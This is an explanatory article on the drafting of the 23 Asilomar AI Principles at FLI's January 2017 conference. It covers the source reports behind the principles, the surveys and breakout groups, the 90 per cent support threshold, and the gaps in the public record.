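# How the 23 Asilomar AI Principles were drafted and winnowed

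## What are the Asilomar AI Principles, and what is known about how they were written?

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should research, build and govern artificial intelligence (AI). They came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in January 2017 at Asilomar, a venue on the Californian coast. Asilomar is best known for a 1975 meeting where biologists agreed on limits to recombinant DNA research. FLI is a non-profit founded in 2014 that tries to steer powerful technologies towards benefit and away from large-scale risks. The conference organisers drafted a list of proposals, revised it with the people they had invited, and kept a proposal only if at least 90 per cent of those people supported it.

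Because of the 90 per cent rule, the published text contains only principles that nearly everyone at the meeting could support. FLI's account of the drafting leaves out the proposals that fell short.

### The conference and its aim

Asilomar was FLI's second conference on AI. The first, in Puerto Rico in 2015, led to two open letters, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons. They drew tens of thousands of signatures, according to FLI's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The second conference ran from the evening of Thursday 5 January 2017 to midday on Sunday 8 January, directly after a workshop for researchers who held FLI grants. According to Ariel Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), the programme covered economics on Friday, human-level AI and superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) on Saturday, and law, policy and ethics on Sunday morning. The speakers included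 Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind and Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union. Elon Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped fund the event and sat on its superintelligence panel.

FLI has described the purpose in two ways. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), its post about the drafting, gives the aim as "to discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist". The newsletter says that groups had met to discuss "what basic principles we could all agree on". The first wording leaves open whether any shared vision exists, while the second assumes some agreement. The second is closer to what the procedure could deliver, because a list of near-unanimous statements will look like a shared vision even if the people behind it disagree about everything left off. One attendee, the philosopher Patrick Lin, doubted that there was an AI community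 at all. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), he called the field a "Frankenstein-stitching together of various communities", with no common training or licensing.

### The 23 principles

FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), the page with the official text, sorts the principles into three groups. The titles below are FLI's, and the summaries are paraphrases.

| Group | Principle | Gist |
| --- | --- | --- |
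| Research issues | 1. Research Goal | Create beneficial intelligence, not undirected intelligence |
| | 2. Research Funding | Pair investment in AI with money for research on its beneficial use |
| | 3. Science-Policy Link | Healthy exchange between researchers and policy-makers |
| | 4. Research Culture | Cooperation, trust and transparency among developers |
| | 5. Race Avoidance | Teams cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety |
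| Ethics and values | 6. Safety | Safe and secure systems, verifiably so where feasible |
| | 7. Failure Transparency | A way to find out why a system caused harm |
| | 8. Judicial Transparency | Explanations that a human authority can audit |
| | 9. Responsibility | Designers and builders have a stake in the moral consequences |
| | 10. Value Alignment | Highly autonomous systems act in line with human values |
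| | 11. Human Values | Respect for dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity |
| | 12. Personal Privacy | People's right to control the data they generate |
| | 13. Liberty and Privacy | No unreasonable loss of liberty from AI's use of personal data |
| | 14. Shared Benefit | Benefit and empower as many people as possible |
| | 15. Shared Prosperity | Share the wealth from AI broadly |
| | 16. Human Control | Humans choose whether and how to delegate decisions |
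| | 17. Non-subversion | Power over advanced AI should improve civic processes, not subvert them |
| | 18. AI Arms Race | Avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |
| Longer-term issues | 19. Capability Caution | No strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI |
| | 20. Importance | Plan for advanced AI with care that matches its possible effects |
| | 21. Risks | Mitigate risks, above all catastrophic ones, in proportion to expected impact |
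| | 22. Recursive Self-Improvement | Strict controls on systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves |
| | 23. Common Good | Superintelligence only for all humanity and widely shared ideals |

### How FLI drafted the list

FLI's organisers began by reading existing reports on AI and compiling a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They condensed these into candidate principles, then surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the list heavily based on their answers. At Asilomar, small breakout groups discussed the revised list. Their comments led to some new principles, some better wordings and, in several cases, competing versions of a single principle. The organisers then ran a final survey of all attendees to measure support for each version. Each of the 23 principles that FLI kept had at least 90 per cent support.

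Principle 2 ends with four sample research questions, three of which closely match questions that headed sessions in the conference programme. For instance, both include a question about how to "grow our prosperity through automation". The programme continues "without leaving people lacking income or purpose", and the principle continues "while maintaining people's resources and purpose". FLI has not said who wrote principle 2. The overlap suggests that these questions came from the organisers who planned the sessions and changed only lightly during the surveys and discussions, though both texts could also draw on an earlier FLI document.

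### How good the record is

Almost everything in that account of the stages comes from FLI's post, which FLI changed after publishing it. The post is dated 18 January 2017, ten days after the conference closed, yet FLI writes in it that the principles "have since become" one of the most influential sets of their kind, which nobody could have written so soon. In its newsletter of 2 February, FLI also quoted two passages from its "recent post" on the process that are not in the post today. One was about people having "a huge responsibility and opportunity to shape it for the best"; the present opening sentence has a milder version of the phrase. FLI therefore condensed the post at some unknown later date, and the original may have described the drafting in more detail, or differently.

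Gizmodo, a technology news site, reported the 90 per cent rule within weeks of the conference, so the evidence for the rule does not depend on the rewritten text. It also reported that discussions had often been contentious. The article is hardly independent confirmation, because it quotes two people from the meeting, Lin and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, whom it presents as a participant and whom Conn lists among the local organisers. It also gets some details wrong. It attaches the name "value alignment" to principle 11 instead of principle 10, and later gives the number of principles as 32 instead of 23.

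The evidence for the list's wording is much better. FLI rewrote its account of the drafting, but there is no sign that it changed the principles themselves. The two principles that Gizmodo printed in full, 11 and 16, match FLI's present text exactly. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2017) referred to eleven principles by number on 1 February, in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, and every number matches the present order. A California legislative resolution, hosted on LegiScan, reproduces all 23 principles and differs from FLI's text by little more than a comma in principle 12.

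Interviews form the largest body of further material. FLI's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* links to fifteen of them, with researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Francesca Rossi, and to a series of articles on single principles. The interviews mainly record what people thought of the finished wording. The computer scientist Dan Weld, whom FLI quotes in its post as one of the researchers who signed, agreed with principle 19 but added, "Yet this principle bothers me", because it seemed to hint that superhuman AI was close. The interviews contain less about the drafting. Conn asked Lin about the highlights of the conference, the reasons for signing and eight of the principles, but not about the surveys or anything the attendees had rejected. Lin volunteered that FLI's work resembled a "meta-analysis" of earlier proposals, which is a clue to the first list. Three of the fifteen interviewees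 (Susan Craw, John Havens and Susan Schneider) are not among the people FLI named as present at Asilomar, so they may have had no part in the drafting.

Accounts from attendees are scarce outside FLI's website, and the conference rules help to explain why. The meeting ran under what Conn called a "FrieNDA", a friendly non-disclosure agreement, and FLI posted talks and slides only with the speaker's approval. The blogger Scott Alexander attended and published *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* on Slate Star Codex the following month. The post explained that conference policy discouraged detailed reports of who said what, but it did describe a lunch session in which tables debated the wording and which principles to support. This account is partial, since Alexander sat at one table and heard about the others from friends.

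### The August date

FLI's page of principles gives its publication date as 11 August 2017, and later reference works have copied that date, including the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's glossary. The principles must have been first published earlier. On 31 January, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre whose founders had spoken at Asilomar, reported in *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) that the 23 principles were already collecting signatures. On 1 February, Hibbard was responding to the "recently published" list, and the Guardian ran a critical article by Jack Stilgoe and Andrew Maynard (2017), *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*. Maynard had been at the conference.

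FLI offers no explanation. The August date most likely belongs to a later version of the page, perhaps from a reorganisation of the website, and the signature counts are consistent with this. Gizmodo reported nearly 2,300 endorsements in early February. The text of FLI's page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, 3,542 in all, while a counter at the top shows 5,720. FLI evidently updated different parts of the page at different times.

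It is less clear how long before 31 January the list appeared. FLI's post is dated 18 January, and Conn's *Anca Dragan Interview* (2017), dated a day later, already mentions the principles in its introduction. But FLI left the date on the post unchanged when it rewrote the text, so its date labels are weak evidence of what readers could see on a given day. The list was public by the end of January at the latest. That left at most just over three weeks for anyone to edit it after the conference closed, rather than the seven months that the August date would suggest.

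### What is missing

Five records that would settle most questions about the drafting have not come to light in public.

The most important missing records are the candidate lists, both the one FLI sent out before the conference and the revised one it brought to Asilomar. Without them, it is hard to show that a subject absent from the 23 principles was proposed and rejected rather than never proposed. For example, Hibbard refused to sign because the principles do not require developers to disclose the purpose and workings of advanced AI systems, and thought that an invitation to Asilomar would have been a chance to argue for such a principle. It is not known whether anyone else argued for it there and lost.

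FLI says that several principles went to the final survey in competing versions, but it doesn't identify those principles or give the rejected wordings. Those texts would be needed to test directly whether the procedure made a principle weaker, vaguer or more qualified than a rival wording. One can instead compare the final wording with documents from outside the process, but this can show a difference and seldom its cause.

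The survey questions are not public either. FLI writes that the final survey measured "the level of support for each version of each principle". Attendees may have answered yes or no, or marked a point on a scale that FLI then converted to a percentage, and they may or may not have been able to answer "no opinion". The meaning of a 90 per cent result depends on which format FLI used.

FLI surveyed "the full set of attendees", but the number who replied is also unknown. The number of attendees is uncertain too. Conn's page names roughly 155 people in the caption to a group photograph and a list of those not pictured, but the names include several FLI organisers and omit Hassabis, who gave a talk and sat on two panels.

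FLI has said that each of the 23 principles reached 90 per cent support, but it has given no exact figure for any of them. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a principle had everybody's support or barely passed, and there is no record of any proposal that just missed the threshold.

Some of this material may still exist. Attendees almost certainly saw the first list, since they suggested improvements to it, so more than a hundred people may still have copies in their email. FLI presumably kept its survey data. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded FLI and helped organise the conference, also told the institute's story in the epilogue to his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, which SuperSummary's study guide outlines.

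## Which reports and ideas went into the first list?

FLI has never published its first list of candidate principles, but several documents that its organisers could have read are public. Seven of the 23 final principles closely repeat wording from earlier texts. Most of the principles on advanced AI have no counterpart in the official reports of 2016 and probably came from FLI or people close to it.

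### How the organisers made the first list

According to FLI's short account, the organisers compiled a long list of views from existing reports, then tried to distil it into principles by "identifying areas of overlap and potential simplification".

Looking for overlap favours ideas that several authors share, so a good idea that appears in only one report can drop out. Simplification turns proposals that differ in detail into one sentence general enough to cover them all. Both steps push a list towards short, broad statements, and both happened before any attendee had answered a survey, so the 90 per cent rule is not the only possible reason the final text is general. FLI has not explained how much overlap an idea needed, or whether the organisers added ideas of their own.

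FLI names none of the reports, and no reading list is known. Similar content in a report and a principle suggests that the report was a source but does not prove it, since any two groups writing about AI are likely to ask for safety. Shared unusual wording is much better evidence.

The best clue to the reading list is Patrick Lin's comparison of FLI's work to a "meta-analysis" of earlier proposals. In the interview with Conn, Lin contrasted this with issuing another set of principles "like Stanford did or IEEE or the White House". (The IEEE is a professional body for engineers.) Lin was an attendee giving his impression of the work, so he may not have known what the organisers had read. Gizmodo also named these three institutions as earlier authors of AI guidelines, but this is probably not independent evidence, because Gizmodo had interviewed Lin and its article also uses his phrase "best-of-breed".

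"Meta-analysis" is a generous term for what FLI did. A medical meta-analysis lists the studies it pooled and explains how they were chosen, and FLI has done neither. Pooling also works best when the studies are independent, and these reports were not. The White House report cites the Stanford one and includes FLI's 2015 Puerto Rico conference in its references. The IEEE report acknowledges the people behind the other two, as well as FLI for its research priorities. Some of the overlap that FLI found in 2016 may therefore have come from its own earlier work.

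### The three reports that Lin named

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) began in December 2014 as a long-running series of assessments of AI and its effects on society. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* by Stone, Brooks and colleagues, came out in September 2016. The 17 authors looked at eight areas of life in a typical North American city. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) explains that they concentrated on specialised tools that were already spreading and mostly left general intelligence aside.

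The panel made three policy recommendations, set out in AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future*:

- Governments at every level should acquire technical expertise in AI.
- Lawmakers should remove obstacles to research on the fairness, security, privacy and social effects of AI systems. The panel had in mind American computer-crime and copyright laws that might stop outsiders from taking a company's system apart to test it.
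- Public and private funders should pay for more interdisciplinary work on AI's effects on society.

In AI100's *Policy and Legal Considerations (Annotated)*, the panel also agreed that regulating "AI" in general would be a mistake, because the risks differ so much from one field to another. That view fits poorly with FLI's search for statements about AI as a whole.

The White House report followed on 12 October 2016. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, drew on five public workshops and 161 responses to a request for comments. It ends with 23 recommendations, the same number as the Asilomar principles by coincidence. Nineteen give a task to some part of the federal government. Under one of them, for example, the Department of Transportation should keep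 developing rules for automated vehicles and drones. The other four address institutions in general, industry, schools and universities, and AI and safety professionals. FLI could hardly have copied many of these recommendations into a list for researchers worldwide without removing the body that was supposed to act.

The council expected human-level general AI to be at least decades away and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It thought the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not those concerns were justified: deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on longer-term capabilities.

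The third document, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), is closest in form to the Asilomar list. More than a hundred people contributed through eight committees, on subjects including personal data, autonomous weapons, economics and law. One committee worked on the safety of general AI and superintelligence. Another wrote four general principles, on human benefit, responsibility, transparency, and education and awareness. The IEEE published the document as a draft for comment and called its proposals "candidate recommendations" because its members had not all agreed on them.

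Besides these three documents, the IEEE's list of acknowledgements includes a British parliamentary report on robotics, a British standard for the ethical design of robots, Japan's proposed rules for AI research and a draft European Parliament report on civil law. These were also available, and FLI's organisers may have read any of them.

### FLI's research priorities and the Partnership on AI

FLI had already produced *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, which accompanied its 2015 open letter on beneficial AI. The paper lists research questions and sets no rules of conduct. The near-term questions cover economics, law and ethics, including liability, privacy and autonomous weapons. The technical ones come under four headings: verification (whether a system meets its specification), validity (whether meeting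 the specification gives the behaviour people want), security against attack, and control by humans after a system has started to run. The paper then applies the same four headings to much more capable systems. Principle 2, with its question about making systems robust "so that they do what we want without malfunctioning or getting hacked", reads like a plain-language version of this agenda.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016 as a forum on good practice, and published eight short commitments called tenets. The organisers of the Asilomar conference certainly knew of it by the time the principles were public. Anthony Aguirre, one of the local organisers, told Gizmodo that the partnership was a "positive sign" for openness between competing companies.

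### Six ideas compared

The table sets six ideas from the final list against these five documents. The entries are paraphrases, and each gives only the nearest passage.

| Idea | AI100 (Stanford) | National Science and Technology Council (White House) | IEEE | FLI research priorities | Partnership on AI tenets | Asilomar principles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Fund research on how to assess safety | Do not deploy a system without justified confidence in its safety | Systems must be verifiably safe for as long as they operate | Verification, validity, security and control | Robust, reliable and trustworthy technology | 6 |
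| Transparency | Explain decisions to build trust and prevent failures | Transparent results from certain federally funded systems | Measurable levels of transparency for different audiences | No separate heading | Systems that people can understand | 7, 8 |
| Responsibility | Liability is unsettled when nobody foresaw the harm | Ethics teaching for students of AI | Courts and legislatures should clarify liability | Research on liability and professional ethics | Socially responsible researchers | 9 |
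| Privacy | Encourage firms to treat privacy as their own duty | Tackle privacy risks now | People should define, access and manage their data | Research on privacy and surveillance | Protect individuals' privacy | 12, 13 |
| Shared prosperity | Judge policies by whether they spread the benefits | Use public policy to share economic gains | AI may widen gaps within and between countries | Research on jobs and inequality | Benefit as many people as possible | 14, 15 |
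| Long-term risk | No imminent threat to humankind | Little effect on current policy | Build safety in early, since adding it later may be hard | Research on controlling highly capable systems | No tenet | 19 to 23 |

The first five rows fit FLI's account of looking for overlap. Nearly every document touches on each idea, though one group wanted a law, another a standard and a third more research. The documents disagree on the last row, long-term risk. Two of the three reports that Lin named play it down, yet it has its own section in the final list, with five of the 23 principles. A neutral search for overlap would probably not have given it that many.

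### Principles that repeat earlier wording

For seven principles the resemblance extends to the wording.

| Principle | Earlier text | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4. Research Culture | Partnership on AI: a "culture of cooperation, trust, and openness" | "A culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" |
| 6. Safety | IEEE's *General Principles*: "verifiably safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime" | "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime", and verifiably so where feasible |
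| 7. Failure Transparency | IEEE: after harm, it must be possible "to discover the root cause" | After harm, "it should be possible to ascertain why" |
| 11. Human Values | IEEE: "human rights, freedoms, human dignity, and cultural diversity" | "human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity" |
| 14. Shared Benefit | Partnership on AI: "benefit and empower as many people as possible" | "benefit and empower as many people as possible" |
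| 15. Shared Prosperity | National Science and Technology Council: "the economic benefits created by AI are shared broadly" | "The economic prosperity created by AI should be shared broadly" |
| 23. Common Good | Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014): "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" | "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" |

The IEEE matches, taken together, are the strongest evidence of borrowing. The IEEE committee listed three concerns in a row under its principle on human benefit, and all three appear in the Asilomar list, as principles 11, 6 and 7, which is probably not a coincidence. Both groups may have worked from some earlier text, or an FLI draft may have reached the IEEE committee, but FLI is more likely to have been the borrower because the IEEE's version was published first. Principle 12 may have a related origin. It gives people the right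 to "access, manage and control" the data they generate, and the IEEE's committee on personal data wrote of people's need to "define, access, and manage" theirs.

The IEEE document may have come out too late to influence the first list. It is dated 13 December 2016, only 23 days before the conference opened. In that time FLI would have had to read it, finish the first list, survey the attendees "extensively" and revise the list. The organisers may have worked fast or seen an advance draft. Or the IEEE's wording may not have been in the first list, and an attendee may have suggested it in the survey. The Stanford and White House reports don't have this timing problem. At least one Stanford author, the law professor Ryan Calo, was also at Asilomar, where Lin caught up with him.

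Lin did not mention the Partnership on AI, but principle 14 reproduces the key phrase of the partnership's first tenet exactly, and principle 4 repeats the key phrase of its last tenet with one noun changed. Large companies developing AI founded the partnership and had already endorsed this wording in public, so it was a safe choice for a list that needed wide support, including from industry. It is not known whether the organisers chose it for that reason.

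### From the reports to principles 7 and 8

Transparency is one idea that the drafters condensed. The IEEE's committee on general principles called a system transparent if people can discover how and why it made a particular decision. The IEEE then distinguished five audiences. Users need a simple account of what the system is doing so that they can trust it, and certifiers need to examine its processes. Accident investigators need to trace the internal steps that led to an accident, and judges, juries and lawyers need evidence. The public needs enough information to have confidence in a disruptive technology such as driverless cars.

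Because these needs differ, the committee wanted new standards with measurable, testable levels of transparency. It suggested a different mechanism for each audience, such as a button that makes a household robot explain its last action, or a secure store of sensor data like an aircraft's flight recorder. Under its separate principle on responsibility, it wrote that manufacturers must be able to account for why a system operates as it does. It also proposed that producers and users register systems, including their intended use, training data and algorithms.

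The White House report raised transparency in response to some American judges' use of software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had presented evidence that one commercial tool gave racially biased scores. Speakers at the government's workshops responded by calling for public bodies to be more open when they use AI, and to give some explanation of any decision based on it. Other experts there warned that advanced systems are inherently hard to explain. The National Science and Technology Council made a narrow recommendation. Federal agencies that fund AI for "consequential decisions about individuals" by state and local governments should review their grant terms to ensure that the products they pay for are sufficiently transparent and come with evidence that they are effective and fair.

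The Stanford panel was interested in who enforces the rules. AI100's *Guidelines for the Future* cited a study of privacy regulation in which transparency requirements had let campaign groups and the media hold companies to account. The panel's recommendation on legal obstacles to research had a similar purpose, because outsiders cannot check a system that the law forbids them to examine.

Two principles in the final list cover this. Principle 7 reads, "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." Principle 8 requires an autonomous system involved in judicial decisions to provide "a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority". Principle 7 corresponds to the IEEE's example of an accident investigator. Principle 8 is closer to the White House's example of judges using risk scores than to the IEEE's courtroom example, in which lawyers examine a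 past accident. The IEEE's law committee also asked how to make governments' use of AI transparent, so it is another possible source for principle 8.

The principles omit the reasons behind these ideas. The White House report discussed explanations because of evidence that a tool was biased, but principle 8 does not mention bias, and a judge could find an explanation satisfactory without learning that a score was unfair to one group. Principle 7 does not state whether the purpose of finding a cause is to compensate a victim, repair the system or assign blame, each of which requires different information.

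The principles also omit the reports' details about who must do what. In the reports, manufacturers account for their systems, producers register them, agencies check their grants and lawmakers change the law. Principle 7 assigns no one a task, so a company could endorse it and still expect someone else to build the recording equipment, keep the data and pay for the investigation. Principle 8 mentions a human authority that can audit the explanation, but it places the requirement on the system and doesn't specify whether the developer or the court must make sure that an explanation exists.

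The condensed version omits some details that would have made the principles stricter and others that would have made them more lenient. It leaves out the IEEE's separate levels for different audiences and the White House's concern with any consequential decision about a person. Someone whom a system turns down for a loan has no claim under principle 8, and has one under principle 7 only if the refusal counts as harm. The condensed version also leaves out the experts' warning that some systems are hard to explain. Principle 6 calls for verified safety only "where applicable and feasible", but principles 7 and 8 have no such exception, so on that point they are stricter than the cautious passages in the White House report.

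The organisers may not have made all these cuts themselves. After the first list, the wording went through two surveys and a round of group discussion, any of which could have removed a reason or a condition. The condensed wording was clearly easier to agree on. An engineer worried about crashes and a lawyer worried about biased sentencing can both accept that people should be able to find out what went wrong, without settling whose problem comes first or who should pay.

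### Ideas that the official reports did not supply

Several principles have a looser basis in the reports. Principle 2, on research funding, resembles the third Stanford recommendation, though FLI added that the money should accompany investment in AI itself. Principle 3, on links between researchers and policy-makers, generalises requests for more expertise in government and for regular updates from industry. Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) write in *Section III* that the goal of AI applications "must be to create value for society", and Principle 1 begins in much the same way. The principle's contrast between beneficial and undirected intelligence is closer to FLI's 2015 letter on beneficial AI, which urged researchers to work on AI's benefits to society as well as its capabilities. Principle 18 is about autonomous weapons, the subject of FLI's other 2015 letter.

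The principles on advanced AI are harder to trace to the three reports. Principle 19 warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, "there being no consensus". Tegmark, one of the conference organisers, had used the same reasoning against the Stanford report soon after it came out. In a news article carried by the website gotcha!, he called the report's claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible "controversial and viewed by some AI researchers as too pessimistic". This is only one remark, but it suggests that principle 19 was written more to answer the Stanford report than to summarise it. It also shows that an organiser knew the report months before the conference.

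Principle 22 calls for strict controls on systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves. The White House report describes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors, but the council doubted that this would happen and proposed no controls. FLI had treated such an explosion as a subject for serious work in its research priorities, which included the question of how to verify systems that modify themselves. Principle 21's concern with existential risks is closer to FLI's own mission than to anything the council or the Stanford panel recommended.

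Principle 23 is based on a book by Bostrom, who was on the conference's superintelligence panel. The book proposes a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, and FLI kept the name and most of the sentence. The book also discusses how a race between developers could lead them to neglect safety, which is the concern of principle 5. Neither the Stanford panel nor the council made a recommendation about such races. The passage closest to principle 20 is in the IEEE document, whose committee on advanced AI expected effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolutions. The principle goes further, describing "a profound change in the history of life on Earth".

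Bostrom's case shows how hard it is to separate the organisers' ideas from the attendees'. The organisers could have taken principle 23 from his book when they drew up the first list, or Bostrom or someone else could have suggested it in the survey. FLI gathered more principles from attendees before the conference and at Asilomar, but it has not identified any of those principles.

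## How did the surveys and group discussions change the list?

Attendees at Asilomar changed the list a good deal. They added principles, reworded others and kept at least two out by withholding support. But FLI's organisers wrote the lists that attendees commented on and decided which suggestions to use and which wordings to put to the vote.

The epilogue to Tegmark's *Life 3.0* gives the fullest account of how the list changed, in much more detail than FLI's short post. Tegmark names some of the people who did the work and, in an endnote, gives the score of one principle that failed, the only such score on public record. He was an organiser, and his account is enthusiastic. He presents it as written on the flight home on 9 January 2017, but it mentions more than a thousand researchers who signed the list online, so he must have added to it later.

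| Stage | Who took part | What came out | Who decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First list, by December 2016 | Lucas Perry and others at FLI | One list of short principles | FLI |
| First survey, December 2016 | People due to attend; number of replies unknown | Opinions, rewordings and new proposals | FLI, which wrote the revised list |
| Breakout groups, 6 and 7 January 2017 | Attendees | New principles, better wordings, competing versions | Groups proposed, organisers compiled |
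| Final survey, probably 7 or 8 January | All attendees; number of replies unknown | A level of support for each version | Attendees voted, FLI applied the 90 per cent rule |

### Before the conference

FLI had worked in a similar way before. Tegmark writes that the organisers of its 2015 Puerto Rico conference collected ideas for safety research, asked for comments on the growing list and distilled it into research priorities, which they finished after hearing from participants. Almost everyone there signed the accompanying letter. Tegmark mentions no vote on individual items in 2015, so the final survey at Asilomar was probably new.

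Perry, one of the conference's local organisers, read the reports for the first list and extracted the opinions in them. Tegmark names five of the reports in his notes, including the three that Lin mentioned. Aguirre began condensing the opinions, and the team finished the job in a series of long conference calls. They grouped similar views and cut what Tegmark calls "redundant bureaucratic verbiage". They also added influential opinions that people had expressed only in talks or other informal settings. This gave the organisers a lot of freedom, because they alone judged which unpublished opinions were influential. The principles on advanced AI may well have entered the list this way, since the official reports contained so little on that subject.

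FLI sent the list to participants in the month before the conference. Tegmark admits it still had "plenty of ambiguity, contradiction and room for interpretation". If the list already drew on the IEEE's report of 13 December, it probably went out in the second half of the month, and participants had to answer over the holidays.

It is unclear what FLI asked in this first survey. FLI writes that it "extensively surveyed attendees", while Tegmark describes collecting opinions and suggestions for improved or new principles. Attendees may have scored each principle or only sent comments. FLI then used the responses to produce a "significantly revised" list, and neither FLI nor Tegmark mentions a vote on the result. The organisers could therefore have left out a suggestion because they found it unclear, redundant or eccentric, without testing how much support it had. Proposals dropped at this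 stage were never subject to the 90 per cent rule, so even complete results from the final survey would not include them.

Some of the attendees' suggestions came from people close to FLI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said its researchers and advisers had helped to "develop and agree" the principles, but did not say which ones or at what stage. Tallinn, a co-founder of the centre, also belonged to FLI and helped pay for the conference.

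### Two days of discussion

Conn's programme lists lunch at noon and breakout sessions from one to three o'clock on both the Friday and the Saturday. Alexander and the computer scientist Bart Selman remember discussing the principles over lunch, so the discussions probably began there and continued into the sessions. That leaves at most six hours of discussion over the two days, and less if some sessions covered other subjects.

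According to Tegmark, the small groups discussed the principles that interested them most. If so, the people who cared most about a subject did most of the rewriting, and a principle that no group picked went to the vote as FLI had drafted it. Some groups may have worked differently, because the moderator of Alexander's group seems to have gone through the suggestions one by one.

The mood of the discussions also varied. In Conn's *Bart Selman Interview* (2017), Selman, who sat on the conference's scientific organising committee and had reason to think well of the list, recalled that the reaction to most principles was "well of course this sounds good" and that only some were changed. Alexander, writing on Slate Star Codex, considered most of the principles "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch brilliant people debate them. Friends at other tables reported reactions ranging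 from eye-rolling to deep emotional investment, and Alexander's girlfriend said that some tables had done everything short of coming to blows.

Alexander's own table was calm, which he credited to its moderator, a Harvard philosophy professor who explained the moral reasoning behind each suggestion, encouraged debate and then led the group to what seemed in hindsight "the obviously correct answer". His description could fit a moderator who helped people find a view they shared or one who talked them into the moderator's own. Another table might have found serious faults in the same principle. FLI has not explained how it chose the moderators or what it asked them to do.

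No participant has publicly said which principles caused the arguments, but some have described subjects they thought received too little attention. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, Weld said he had found no good moment to raise the point that AI would surpass people at many specific tasks long before it matched them in general, and that these narrower systems brought their own risks. He had also hoped for more discussion of how machines could explain what they had learned. Lin told Gizmodo that people at Asilomar talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but little about what those values were. Both men were describing the whole event, so the gaps may have been in the talks rather than the breakout groups.

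The groups' comments then went back to the organisers. Tegmark writes that he, Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark, another of FLI's founders, gave up sleep and lunch to compile everything in time for the next steps. He doesn't describe how they decided which comments to adopt, which to turn into competing versions and which to leave out, or whether the groups checked the results. Of all the stages at which FLI controlled the drafting, this one probably affected the wording most, since attendees could vote only for versions that the organisers had put in the survey.

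The last breakout session ended at three o'clock on Saturday afternoon, and people left at one o'clock on Sunday. If the groups were still discussing principles on Saturday, the organisers had at most 22 hours to compile the versions, run the survey, count the answers and choose which principles to keep. The published programme has no slot for any of this. Before people left, the organisers passed a sign-up sheet for the finished principles around the auditorium. This suggests that the list was close to its final form by Sunday, because rewriting a principle after people had endorsed it would have been awkward.

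### The final survey

Tegmark writes that some principles got more than 97 per cent support in the final survey, but he does not identify them. He also writes that the rule removed "some popular principles", including more than one of his personal favourites. Since 23 principles survived and at least two were removed, the survey must have contained at least 25, plus the competing versions, and possibly many more.

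Tegmark names one failed principle, "Consciousness caution": "There being no consensus, we should avoid strong assumptions" about whether advanced AI would have, or need, consciousness or feelings. It went through many versions, and in the last one the drafters replaced "consciousness", which Tegmark calls a controversial word, with "subjective experience". The principle got 88 per cent support. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, put the number of participants at 150. If all of them answered, 132 people supported the principle, three short of the 135 it needed.

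This case shows that rewording did not always save a principle. Principle 19 in the final list, "Capability Caution", has almost the same title and the same opening words as the rejected principle. Probably one person wrote both, or one was modelled on the other. The rejected principle, which was about AI's inner life rather than the limits of its abilities, fell slightly short of the support it needed from attendees.

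FLI measured support for each version of a principle, so two competing versions of the same principle could both have passed 90 per cent. The natural solution would have been to take the more popular one, but FLI has not said whether two versions ever did both pass or, if so, what it did.

Tegmark calls the discussions "thorny and sometimes contentious", yet they ended in scores of 97 per cent, and he says the agreement astonished the organisers. Part of the explanation is that he reports high agreement on "many" of the principles, not all, and the final list leaves out those that scored badly. Another part may be that people were arguing about wording, and a group that disliked FLI's sentence could propose its own version and then vote for it.

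People could also support a principle without liking it much. Weld was "a little bit torn" about signing, because of the wording of many principles and because some proposals seemed much more important than others. He signed anyway because he thought the spirit of the list was right. A survey of support for each principle could not measure such differences in importance, because a principle everyone thought harmless would score as well as one everyone thought vital.

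There may also have been some social pressure. Alexander joked, about the talks and the applause, that the conference made it common knowledge that everyone valued research on aligning AI, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Passing a sheet round a full auditorium also puts some pressure on people to sign, and Tegmark says only that "most" participants felt comfortable endorsing all the principles on it. People would have felt less of this pressure in the survey if they answered in private, but neither Tegmark nor FLI says whether they did.

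### When FLI set the 90 per cent bar

FLI probably chose the 90 per cent bar after seeing the results of the final survey. Tegmark describes the high scores and then writes, "This consensus allowed us to set a high bar". Read literally, this means that the scores came first. He helped to prepare the survey, so he was in a position to know.

But this is only one sentence in a popular book, and Tegmark could have written it even if the organisers had always planned to require near-unanimity and had left only the exact figure open. The other sources do not settle the matter. FLI does not say in its present post when the figure was chosen, and Gizmodo wrote only that FLI had applied the rule "to set a high bar".

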